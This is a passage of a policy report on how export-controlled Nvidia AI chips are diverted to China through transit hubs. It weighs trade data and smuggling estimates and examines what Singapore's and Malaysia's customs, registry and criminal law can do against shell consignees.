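# AI chip diversion through transit hubs: what customs, company registries and prosecutors can do about shell consignees

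## How a controlled chip reaches a company in a third country

AI chip diversion means sending export-controlled artificial-intelligence chips to a user or country other than the one the seller declared or the US government licensed. The goods are the processors that do the heavy computation in data centres, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia, and the servers that hold them. Since October 2022, sellers have needed a US licence to send the most powerful of these to China. A buyer in China who cannot get them directly may get them through a company in a third country, often a transit hub, which is a jurisdiction that handles large volumes of other countries' trade. Some of these companies run real businesses, but others have little more than an address, a director and a bank account. US officers cannot seize goods or arrest anyone in a hub on their own authority, so enforcement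 there depends heavily on the hub's own customs, company and criminal law.

### What the United States controls, and why

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern trade in goods with both civilian and military uses. Each controlled item has a classification number: 3A090 for advanced AI chips, 4A090 for computers that contain them, and entries ending in ".z" for chips and servers that would otherwise fall under another heading. A note by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, groups all of these as "advanced computing items".

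The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first controls on 7 October 2022 and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). An alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes their purpose as limiting the computing power that companies headquartered in China can obtain for frontier AI, which has military as well as civilian uses. These controls require a licence for exports but do not ban them. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved licence applications for some chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

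Policy towards third countries has been less steady. A rule of January 2025 would have set up worldwide licensing in tiers, but BIS announced that May that it would not enforce it. BIS did not add a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, among others, until November 2026. Before that, a US seller could generally ship to an ordinary Singaporean buyer without a licence. (Hong Kong is different because, as Morrison Foerster notes, US export rules count it as part of China.) In most of the known Southeast Asian cases, the problem was therefore who the buyer really was and where the servers went next, rather than the stated destination.

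### Exports, reexports and transfers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) define an export mainly as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States. The bureau's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines a reexport as a shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer occurs when the item passes from one person to another within a single foreign country. All three can require a US licence.

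According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)*, a US-origin item remains subject to US export regulations however many times someone resells or reexports it. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, but a separate rule extends the regulations to certain foreign-made products that are the direct product of US technology or software. A Singaporean company that sends a server covered by these rules to Malaysia is therefore making a reexport under US law, whether or not Singapore's own law regulates the shipment.

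In-country transfers deserve more attention than they usually get, because a sale between two companies in the same warehouse district crosses no border and so need not produce a customs declaration. In a commentary on Singapore's role in the chip trade, the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026) argues that entry and exit points are relatively well regulated and that the gap is in between, once goods are inside a warehouse.

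### The parties to a shipment

Firms such as Dell, Super Micro and Hewlett Packard Enterprise build servers with Nvidia chips and sell them to data-centre operators directly or through intermediaries (Fortune, *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*, 2025). Nvidia does not usually sell finished servers to the operators itself. The supplier in a diversion case may therefore be one of these manufacturers or a distributor later in the supply chain. A freight forwarder arranges the transport and often the paperwork, and may hold the goods for days without owning them.

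For the receiving side, the Bureau of Industry and Security has definitions that applicants must use on a licence application:

- The **purchaser** is the person abroad who contracts to buy the item for delivery to the ultimate consignee.
- An **intermediate consignee** takes possession as an agent, in order to deliver the item to someone else. It may be a bank or a forwarder.
- The **ultimate consignee** is the principal party abroad who receives the item. It cannot be a forwarder or other intermediary.
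- The **end user** receives the item and actually uses it.

One company can fill several of these roles. If a data-centre operator orders servers from the manufacturer and installs them in its own building, it is the purchaser, ultimate consignee and end user.

Distributors make the end user harder to identify. Shipping Solutions, an export software vendor that relays the US Census Bureau's clarifications, explains that a foreign buyer who passes goods on to a known user is an intermediate consignee. A buyer who puts them into stock for later sale is the ultimate consignee, since nobody can be sure that the goods will move again. An honest distributor may therefore appear in the US filing as the ultimate consignee of servers that it intends to sell. It also does not have to name its customers. The Census Bureau's *Who Is the Ultimate Consignee?* (2023) discusses a buyer who refuses to do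 so for competitive reasons. The exporter shows due diligence by asking, but may not get an answer.

### What makes a consignee a shell

A shell consignee is a consignee with little or no real business that stands in for the true receiver of the goods. A company must meet both parts of this definition. A holding company with no staff and one asset is not a shell consignee if it does not hide the true receiver. A distributor with two hundred employees is not one either, because it has a real business, even if some of its servers are diverted.

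The reseller is the easiest to confuse with a shell because the two can look identical on paper. Each is named as the receiver, and neither keeps the goods. But a reseller risks its own money and has other customers, other stock and a sales record that an investigator with the right powers could follow. A shell has only one line of business and often uses somebody else's money.

The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group needs a licence for controlled chips because of who owns it, even if it employs hundreds of engineers and openly discloses its shareholders. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports guidance of 31 May 2026 confirming that the requirement, which dates from November 2023, covers subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China wherever those subsidiaries operate. ("D:5" is the US list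 of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China.) Shell companies are useful partly because of this rule, since an unknown local director does not trigger the licence requirement the way an openly named Chinese parent does.

A cloud company with real data centres and real customers can also divert chips. Under US law, reexporting a chip without a required licence is a violation whoever does it. But this kind of company is much harder for an investigator in the hub to detect, because it won't show the usual signs of a shell, such as missing premises or a turnover far too small for the order.

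### Megaspeed as the hard case

Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer, shows how hard it can be to distinguish lawful business from diversion. In November 2026, BIS put it on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties that may not receive specified US-controlled items without a licence. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state in the rule that a diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Singapore is still investigating the company, which maintains that its business is lawful, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

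Megaspeed might well look like a shell to someone who checked only the company register. The filings that Reuters reviewed for AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) show that it took its present name in March 2023 and reported no revenue that year. Its sole owner is another Singapore company, incorporated in October 2023, and the same two people are the only listed officers of both. Reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in October 2025 saw no signs of activity, according to *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026).

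Megaspeed's accounts, however, suggest that it was more than a shell. Its revenue reached US$294 million in 2024, its assets rose from US$33 million to US$3 billion within a year, and it had seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, describes internal records of orders by its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, for thousands of Nvidia servers, and of a seven-year agreement for 96 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia, valued at US$897 million. Reuters could not establish which transactions went through or who ultimately used all the equipment, and the US$13.3 billion total counts some money more than once. Even if the total is heavily discounted for these reasons, this is far more business than a shell has.

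Megaspeed fails the first part of the definition, but it may meet the second, which is standing in for somebody else. One of its largest customers was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba. An entry from March 2025 records a refundable deposit by Apex of US$1.52 billion for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or about US$3.45 million a system. Four months later Speedmatrix ordered 249 Blackwell modules for US$804 million, plus US$136 million of components. That is about US$3.2 million a module without the components and US$3.8 million with them. If the systems and modules are comparable, Apex's deposit covered roughly the full price of the hardware. Cheong and Liang also found that Speedmatrix had pledged equipment to Apex in June 2024 as security for its contractual obligations.

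An arrangement like this could be ordinary project finance, since large customers sometimes pay for capacity in advance and want security when they do. It could also mean that the customer got most of the economic benefit of machines it would have needed a licence to buy, because it was a subsidiary of a Chinese company. The servers might never have left Malaysia. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China* reports that US officials suspect either that Chinese firms used the chips remotely or that the chips physically went to China. No definitive proof of either is public, and Nvidia has repeatedly said that it found no evidence of diversion, Thairath Online reported.

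A customer who rents computing time remotely receives no goods and appears on no consignment note, so shipping terms describe the arrangement poorly. BIS's November 2026 rule now addresses large-scale rental of this sort, though Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable. On the public evidence, Megaspeed is best treated as a real cloud company suspected of diversion, so measures aimed at shell companies would probably have missed it.

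### One shipment, border by border

Suppose a manufacturer in California sells fifty servers to a company in Singapore. That company resells them to one in Malaysia, and they then go from Malaysia to an undeclared destination.

Before the servers leave the United States, the exporter or its agent files Electronic Export Information, a declaration of the goods and the parties, in the government's Automated Export System. US Customs and Border Protection and the Census Bureau see it, and BIS can consult it. The declaration names the Singapore company as ultimate consignee. If the sale needs a licence, BIS also receives an application beforehand, and may receive a Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser. The foreign companies describe their business relationship on this form and sign it, according to the instructions reproduced by CustomsMobile. Most sales to Singapore needed no licence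 until November 2026, so BIS had no application to examine for them.

When the servers arrive, the importer or its agent needs an import permit from Singapore Customs, supported by the supplier's invoice and the airline's waybill. The servers may then sit in a warehouse. When they leave, Singapore Customs receives a second declaration, for export, which names the Malaysian company as consignee. That company files an import declaration with the Royal Malaysian Customs Department.

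For the last leg, the exporter should file an export declaration with the same Malaysian department. In a diversion, the exporter either files nothing or misstates the goods or their destination. The customs service at the true destination may receive an import declaration, but it has no duty to enforce a US control. No US agency automatically receives the documents filed at any border after the first. BIS would learn of the later journey from a reexport licence application, but a diverter has good reason not to file one.

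Every customs document in this example could be accurate up to the last leg, because the servers did go to Singapore and then to Malaysia. The false statement may be in what the Singapore buyer told the manufacturer about the end user. Each customs service sees only its own stretch of the route, and an officer in Singapore who checks the export declaration against the truck's cargo will find that they match.

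In early 2025, Singapore authorities found that servers had gone from the United States to Singapore and then to Malaysia, and prosecutors charged three men with fraud, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Singapore’s Investigation on AI Chip Smuggling Exposes Global Supply Chain Gaps* (2025). The charges are allegations. K. Shanmugam, then minister for home affairs and law, told reporters that the question was whether Malaysia was the final destination or the servers had gone somewhere else, "which we do not know for certain at this point" (quoted in Fortune).

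### Goods, companies and people

A government in Singapore's position can act on the servers, on the company that received them, or on the people behind it. Customs has most of the power over goods. It can inspect a consignment, hold it, or seize it where the local statute allows. It can do so only while the servers are in the territory, which in the example could be a matter of days, and the officer would need some reason to doubt papers that look correct.

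The company registry has more time. It holds the names of directors and shareholders, may hold the name of the beneficial owner (the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the company), and can penalise false filings or remove a company from the register. These measures may have little effect on a shell that has already passed on its fifty servers, because it has little left to lose and its owners can form a new one.

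Prosecutors can charge the people who signed the order or made the false statement, even long after the goods have gone. To do so, they need an offence in local law, evidence that may be in two or three other countries, and a defendant who is still in the country. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Hong Kong, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates all have customs services, company registries and prosecutors, but the grounds on which each may act differ a good deal.

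## Which hubs appear in trade records and estimates

C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks through public records, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025 (C4ADS 2026). They were worth about US$13.4 million in total, while estimates of the whole trade run to billions of dollars. Given how C4ADS found its cases, it is much more likely that it saw only a tiny part of the trade than that the estimates are badly wrong.

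### What shipment records can show

C4ADS searched Southeast Asian trade data and company records, and counted only chips that the documents named. The count misses exporters who described the chips as something else or filed nothing, so the exporters it includes are unlikely to be typical of smugglers. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the volume.

A search for product names would have missed the servers described in Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), which came from one Asian country and were due to leave for another under a false description. That single shipment was worth nine-tenths as much as all 50 of C4ADS's shipments combined.

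C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) also examined contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for US$1.7 million, often as part of large orders for many products. At that price, about US$30,000 a chip, the 50 shipments would amount to some 440 chips. The contracts are good evidence that restricted chips reach China, but they provide little evidence of which hub the chips came through, because regional Chinese resellers often handled the sales.

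An earlier study of similar trade data, by the open-source investigators All Eyes on Wagner (2025), found even less. It identified six shipments worth US$642,060 in total, bound for two Chinese companies. On one of the routes it traced, a Vietnamese company linked to a Chinese group sent batches of 8 and 16 A100 chips to a company in Hong Kong. C4ADS later also found a route through Vietnam, but this is weaker corroboration than it appears, because both groups could find routes only in countries whose shipment records they could search.

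### Comparing two countries' customs totals

Another method, which does not use product names, is to compare two countries' customs records of the same trade. Juniewicz of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, did this in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded US$3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only US$0.6 billion of exports.

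Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction. An exporter has a reason to hide the shipment from Malaysian customs, but selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so the importer has much less reason to hide it from Chinese customs.

The US$3.2 billion gap also has possible innocent explanations. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries usually record the expected destination. If a factory in Malaysia sells a server through Hong Kong, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. The category also includes servers without restricted chips. The gap is better evidence than the 50 shipments of the trade's possible scale, but weaker evidence of what was shipped. It supports little more than the "consistent with" in Juniewicz's title.

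### Where a sale is billed and where the goods arrive

Singapore's importance depends heavily on whether one counts invoices or deliveries. Grunewald and Fist (2025) wrote in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that exports to Singapore made up 18% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. They noted that 300 AI companies were founded in all of Southeast Asia between 2013 and 2024, fewer than in Germany alone, and inferred that a reasonable share of the chips was going to China.

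The 18%, though, reflects where Nvidia's customers receive their invoices, and a multinational's Singapore office can pay for servers that ship directly from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in another country. Singapore's government said in February 2025 that Nvidia products physically delivered there made up less than 1% of the company's revenue, which removes most of the support for the inference.

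Even so, 1% of Nvidia's annual revenue, which was then about US$130 billion, is US$1.3 billion. That ceiling is more than three times the US$390 million of servers in Singapore's fraud case. It is also unclear whether the government's figure includes servers delivered by manufacturers such as Dell, since Nvidia would have sold the chips in them to the manufacturer first.

Singapore's customs service is concerned with deliveries, but its company registry and prosecutors can examine a company with a billing address there even if the servers never enter the country. Megaspeed is an example of how far apart billing and delivery can be. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* shows, using records from the commercial trade database ImportGenius, that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had bought nearly US$2 billion of Nvidia products.

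### Estimates of the total

The published totals for smuggled chips are estimates that start from a few reported cases and add assumptions about how much reporters and investigators missed.

Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They simulated two pathways. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries and reexport them. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy much larger quantities directly from server builders or chip makers, and reexport some of them. They broke each pathway into factors, such as the number of vendors and the chips each sells in a year, then weighted the two pathways by probability and combined them.

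The median can be roughly reconstructed from its inputs. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which uses the same inputs in its own model, gives ranges of 38 to 150 vendors in China and 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor per year. Multiplying the low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale, about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips, give 120,000, which is close to the published median. Journalists have some idea of the number of vendors, since the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 in 2024 and the New York Times nearly 100. They know much less about how many chips each vendor sells, because the two newspapers spoke to only 25 and 11 vendors, respectively.

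In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS figure through 2025. According to Epoch AI, ChinaTalk's cumulative estimate was 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

Epoch AI's own estimate, from April 2026, is the most recent full revision: 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It excludes chips that Chinese customers rent remotely. Epoch AI reached it from two directions:

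- **Diversion.** Epoch AI listed the public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which cover about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted these because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up for cases that nobody has detected, which gave a median of 530,000.
- **Resale.** Epoch AI multiplied vendors by sales, as CNAS had done, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave a median of 700,000.

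The diversion estimate depends most on the assumed detection rate. Epoch AI assumed that between 10% and 80% of diversion is detected, with a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the known cases put 200,000 H100-equivalents into China, the total would be 250,000 at an 80% detection rate and 2 million at a 10% rate. Epoch AI says the available evidence cannot settle which detection rate is right.

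The estimates from CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI are close to one another, but this is only weak evidence that they are accurate. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS number, and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS, so an error in the assumed sales per vendor would affect all three.

Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, also account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list. The Megaspeed entry is based on about 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find when it audited the company in late 2025. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them in additional warehouses, and that two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips. Epoch AI's model allows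 for the possibility that none of these chips were smuggled. Without them, the alleged total falls from 282,000 to about 171,000 H100-equivalents.

Other allegations suggest a higher number. Grunewald relays a report in The Information, based on two people's accounts, that Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips, worth at least US$7.5 billion, into China. It is unclear how many of these chips Megaspeed bought. If the report is accurate, one network moved about half as many chips as Epoch AI's median estimate of the total (466,000 chips, before conversion to H100-equivalents).

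### Why the figures are so far apart

The sources count different things, and each is accurate only if a particular assumption holds.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Figure | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4ADS | Shipments whose records name restricted chips | 2023–25 | US$13.4 million | Exporters describe their goods correctly |
| Juniewicz | Gap between Chinese and Malaysian server totals | 2024–25 | US$3.2 billion | The gap is smuggling, not bookkeeping |
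| Grunewald and Fist | Modelled chips reaching China | 2024 | 140,000 chips | Vendors sell about as much as reporters heard |
| ChinaTalk | Modelled computing power reaching China | 2024–25 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | The CNAS figure for 2024 is a sound base |
| Epoch AI, allegations | Chips allegedly diverted or missing | 2024–25 | 282,000 H100-equivalents | The allegations are true |
| Epoch AI, model | Modelled computing power reaching China | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | About a quarter of diversion comes to light |

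The widest gap is between trade records and court records. In the Super Micro case, US prosecutors allege that US$2.5 billion of servers went to a single pass-through company, nearly 190 times the value of the 50 shipments C4ADS found in three years of trade records. They say most of the company's servers were diverted to China, but explicitly allege only that US$510 million of them arrived there, which is still 38 times the C4ADS total.

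Smugglers need to hide only the last leg of a diversion, so trade databases can record billions of dollars of imports by one company but almost nothing about a later shipment to China. Prosecutors can trace that shipment through messages, bank records and testimony, but only in the cases they investigate.

Diversion to Russia has been easier to trace because, as Grunewald and Fist point out, Ukrainian soldiers recovered Russian military hardware, which let investigators work backwards from the chips inside it. Nobody in China has a similar incentive to collect smuggled servers and publish what they find.

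### What this says about each hub

None of the models breaks down its total by hub, so any ranking has to come from the cases and the trade data, and both are biased. Diversion is easier for researchers to find in a hub that publishes detailed shipment records, and a hub that prosecutes adds to the list of known cases. A hub that does neither can seem to have little diversion even when it has just as much.

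The record of known cases depends partly on who prosecutes, and Singapore is the clearest example. Two entries in Epoch AI's list have a combined value of US$390 million, which matches the total in Singapore's fraud prosecution. They make up more than half of the listed chips outside the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases. If Singapore had charged nobody, the list would be much shorter and Singapore would look better. US cases are selective too. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) covers five prosecutions in cases that American investigators could reach, and a route with no American seller or conspirator is less likely to lead to a US prosecution.

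The evidence on Malaysia is the most varied. It includes the shipment records, the customs gap, the October 2026 seizure and the Megaspeed imports. These sources do not all share the same weakness, so a substantial role for Malaysia is hard to dismiss, although the country also has a large, lawful data-centre industry.

**Hong Kong** appears most often as the last stop before the mainland. The shipments that C4ADS and All Eyes on Wagner traced went there, as did those in a US case against the company Hao Global. According to The Wire China, a courier in that case flew 60 circuit boards for H100 chips, bought for US$10.8 million, from New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* (2026) found Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted chips to Russia from Hong Kong warehouses, but these claims do not prove that any chips were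 delivered.

**Thailand** is not among C4ADS's routes, but the largest alleged diversion may have passed through it. Grunewald reports that a Bangkok company received the US$2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. This is a strong reason to suspect one buyer, but weak evidence of how common diversion through Thailand is.

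**Taiwan** appears mainly as a starting point, because its factories make the chips. In earlier work with the New York Times, C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips. These sources give no shipment counts or route estimates for the **United Arab Emirates**. This gap in the evidence should not count in the country's favour.

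### Do routes move when a hub tightens?

There is little evidence that pressure on one hub has moved the trade to another. Such a shift would be unsurprising, since anyone can set up a shell company online within days for a few thousand dollars, according to Grunewald and Fist.

The most suggestive figures are for Malaysia in early 2025, just after Singapore's arrests. Tom's Hardware, citing Taiwanese trade statistics, reported that Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached US$1.87 billion in March, up 366% from a year earlier. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* put Taiwan's exports of graphics processors to Malaysia at US$3.6 billion for the first quarter, nearly as much as in all of 2024. The April figure was a record US$2.74 billion, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025).

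The timing fits, but other explanations do too. Companies were building data centres in Malaysia, and buyers everywhere had reason to order before the worldwide US licensing rule due to take effect that May. The figures also cover goods entering Malaysia, whereas diversion would show up in goods leaving it. And if physical deliveries to Singapore were worth at most US$1.3 billion a year, a shift away from Singapore cannot explain most of a US$6.45 billion inflow in four months, unless the Singapore figure leaves out a great many finished servers.

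The most direct evidence is an anecdote about a contract. A Chinese AI company had rented computing in a Malaysian data centre through a subsidiary registered in Singapore. When Singapore tightened its scrutiny, the Malaysian operator asked the company to register in Malaysia instead, Tom's Hardware reported. The company quickly moved its legal presence in response to the tighter enforcement, but the servers it rented stayed where they were. The episode therefore shows how easily a company can change hubs, but not where smuggled chips go.

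There is also some evidence that routes persist. Malaysia began requiring permits for shipments of US-origin AI chips in 2025, and its officers were still intercepting servers in transit more than a year later. One seizure is not enough to show whether the requirement reduced the traffic or made it easier to catch.

A proper test of displacement would compare monthly departures from several hubs before and after controls tightened at one of them, and would separate restricted chips from other computers. The US licensing rule of November 2026 may allow such a test. According to WireScreen, it covers shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. India, which is on one of C4ADS's three routes, is not on that list, so a rise in departures from India to Hong Kong during 2027 would be better evidence of displacement than anything available now.

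## When a US chip control has force in the hub's own law

A customs officer in Singapore who learns that fifty AI servers are on their way to Shanghai cannot hold them merely because nobody obtained a US licence. The officer's powers come from Singapore's statutes, and a US control has legal effect there only to the extent that one of those statutes provides.

A hub's law can cover the chips in three ways. They may be on the hub's own control list, in which case they need a local permit whatever the exporter knows about the buyer. A catch-all control may apply if the exporter knows or suspects they are going to a forbidden use. Or the hub may have a special rule that adopts the US control, for instance by requiring a US licence before it issues its own permit. The list and the catch-all are normally part of the hub's strategic-goods law, its statute on trade in military and dual-use items.

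### Singapore's list and weapons test

Singapore's *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2002) forbids anyone to export or tranship listed goods, or bring them into Singapore in transit, without a permit. The current list took effect on 1 December 2025. According to Singapore Customs' *Changes to the Strategic Goods Control Legislations* (2025), it follows the European Union's 2024 dual-use list and the 2024 munitions list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods. The EU list contains items that four international regimes, including Wassenaar, have agreed to control.

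The US control on AI chips is unilateral, meaning no export control regime has agreed to it. A chip that only the US entry 3A090 describes should therefore not be on Singapore's list. Some servers may be on the list for another reason, such as the encryption they contain, so an investigator would still have to check each model.

The act has a catch-all for goods that are on no list. The exporter needs a permit if an officer has given notice that the goods are likely to serve a "relevant activity", or if the exporter knows this or has reasonable grounds to suspect it. A relevant activity is work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or on missiles that can deliver them. An exporter charged because it had grounds for suspicion has a defence if all reasonable inquiries suggested that the goods would not be used for such work.

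Singapore's catch-all control fits AI chips badly because it depends on how a chip will be used, whereas the US rules depend largely on where it is going and who owns the buyer. The same processor can train a customer-service chatbot or help simulate a warhead, and a prosecutor would need evidence of the warhead use. Evidence of a conventional military use, such as picking targets for drones, would not be enough by itself.

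If the fifty servers contain unlisted chips and nobody has reason to suspect a weapons programme, the exporter needs no permit under this act, even when everyone involved knows the servers will end up in Shanghai. Whether somebody lied about the destination is a separate question for customs and fraud law.

The statute's coverage also affects how far officers can investigate. Under section 11, a senior officer can demand documents from anyone able to give information about an activity that the statute regulates. Section 6 regulates brokering, which includes arranging a sale that moves goods between two foreign countries. This rule would be useful against a company that handles only the invoices in Singapore while the servers travel from Taiwan to Malaysia. But it applies only to strategic goods that the minister has specified and to goods with a known or suspected weapons link. Officers can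 share what they collect under the statute with a foreign investigator only on similar conditions.

For a first conviction, the maximum penalty is two years in prison and a fine of S$100,000 or three times the value of the goods, whichever is greater. A repeat offender faces up to three years and a fine of S$200,000 or four times the value. Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips* puts the alleged offences in Singapore's server case at about S$519 million. If those servers had been strategic goods, the maximum fine for a first conviction would have been roughly S$1.56 billion.

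Singapore does use the act when it applies. Singapore Customs' *Strategic Goods Control Overview* describes the prosecution of a freight forwarder that exported controlled military connectors without a permit and declared them as ordinary ones. Because the connectors were on the list, the court could fine the company without asking what the buyer wanted them for.

### Circular 01/2025

On 4 April 2025, five weeks after prosecutors first charged the three men in the server case, Singapore's customs service and trade ministry sent traders a joint circular, *Export Controls on Advanced Semiconductor and Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technologies* (Singapore Customs, 2025). The two agencies noted that several countries had imposed unilateral controls on chips and AI, and that Singapore's own controls follow the multilateral regimes and UN sanctions. They wrote that businesses should nevertheless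 "take into account" other countries' controls, and that the government does not condone companies that use their link with Singapore to get round them.

The circular created no new offence and added no chip to the list. It encourages companies to check customers and end users, watch for warning signs such as abnormal shipping routes, and take legal advice. The only threat of punishment concerns "fraudulent or dishonest practices", which Singapore law already covered. A company that reexported chips in breach of US rules but told the truth to its supplier, its bank and customs would be acting against the government's advice, but not necessarily committing a crime in Singapore.

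"Take into account" could mean anything from weighing a rule to obeying it, and Singapore's government seems content to leave the phrase ambiguous. Its policy hardly changed during 21 months of pressure over Nvidia chips. On 18 February 2025, Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, told parliament that Singapore had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral controls. On 12 November 2026, the government repeated that it does not enforce them in a Ministry of Home Affairs statement, *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*.

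The circular may still help prosecutors indirectly. A trader who has received it will find it harder to claim not to know why an American supplier asks about the end user, and that could bear on whether a false answer was dishonest. Fraud also carries a longer maximum sentence, 20 years compared with two under the strategic-goods act. But a fraud charge requires a lie that investigators can prove.

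### Malaysia's permit for chips leaving the country

Malaysia has gone further than Singapore. On 14 July 2025 its Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced that all exports, transhipments and transits of high-performance US-origin AI chips would need a permit with immediate effect (The Star, *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips*, 2025). The legal text is more complicated than a simple licensing requirement.

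MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) is based on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a catch-all provision. Anyone who plans to ship advanced AI chips out of or through Malaysia must notify the ministry at least 30 days ahead if they know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that the chips are for a "restricted activity". The ministry then decides whether the shipment may proceed, and the exporter applies for a permit.

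A restricted activity is one that supports weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or that involves taking part in transactions with people engaged in such work. Covering transactions makes the Malaysian test somewhat wider than Singapore's, because a sale to a missile institute could qualify even if the chips were for something harmless. The test would be little help against a diverter supplying an ordinary Chinese internet company.

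Donovan & Ho's *MITI directive on export transshipment and transit of advanced artificial intelligence chips* relays the ministry's announcement that every shipment of US-origin chips needs a permit. The directive itself differs. *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, concludes that, on a plain reading of the directive, an exporter who neither knows of nor has grounds to suspect a weapons link need not notify anyone. The directive is broader in one respect, since it covers advanced chips from any country, not only the US.

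The ministry's instructions to exporters fit the broad version better. MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* tells them to compare the product with the technical thresholds, submit an assessment form if it meets or might meet them, and wait to hear whether it needs a permit. These steps apply whether or not the exporter suspects anything, so an honest exporter who follows them will report every advanced chip.

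A dishonest exporter will report nothing, and the wording of section 12 then matters because the guideline ties the penalties to breach of section 12(1). If a court adopts Rahmat Lim's reading, prosecutors would have to prove that the exporter knew of a weapons link or had grounds to suspect one, which is nearly the same difficulty as in Singapore. The permit is therefore a good way to monitor lawful trade, but how well it works against shell companies is uncertain.

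#### The chips and the American licence

The directive describes the chips in almost exactly the terms of the US control. Its code 3U090 corresponds to the American 3A090, and 4U090 covers computers that contain such chips. The main threshold is a "total processing performance" of 4,800, which is calculated as follows:

Total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions a second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because each step counts as two operations, and the bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A chip with a peak rate of 150 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers scores 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, which is the threshold. Chips with lower scores can also qualify if their performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough.

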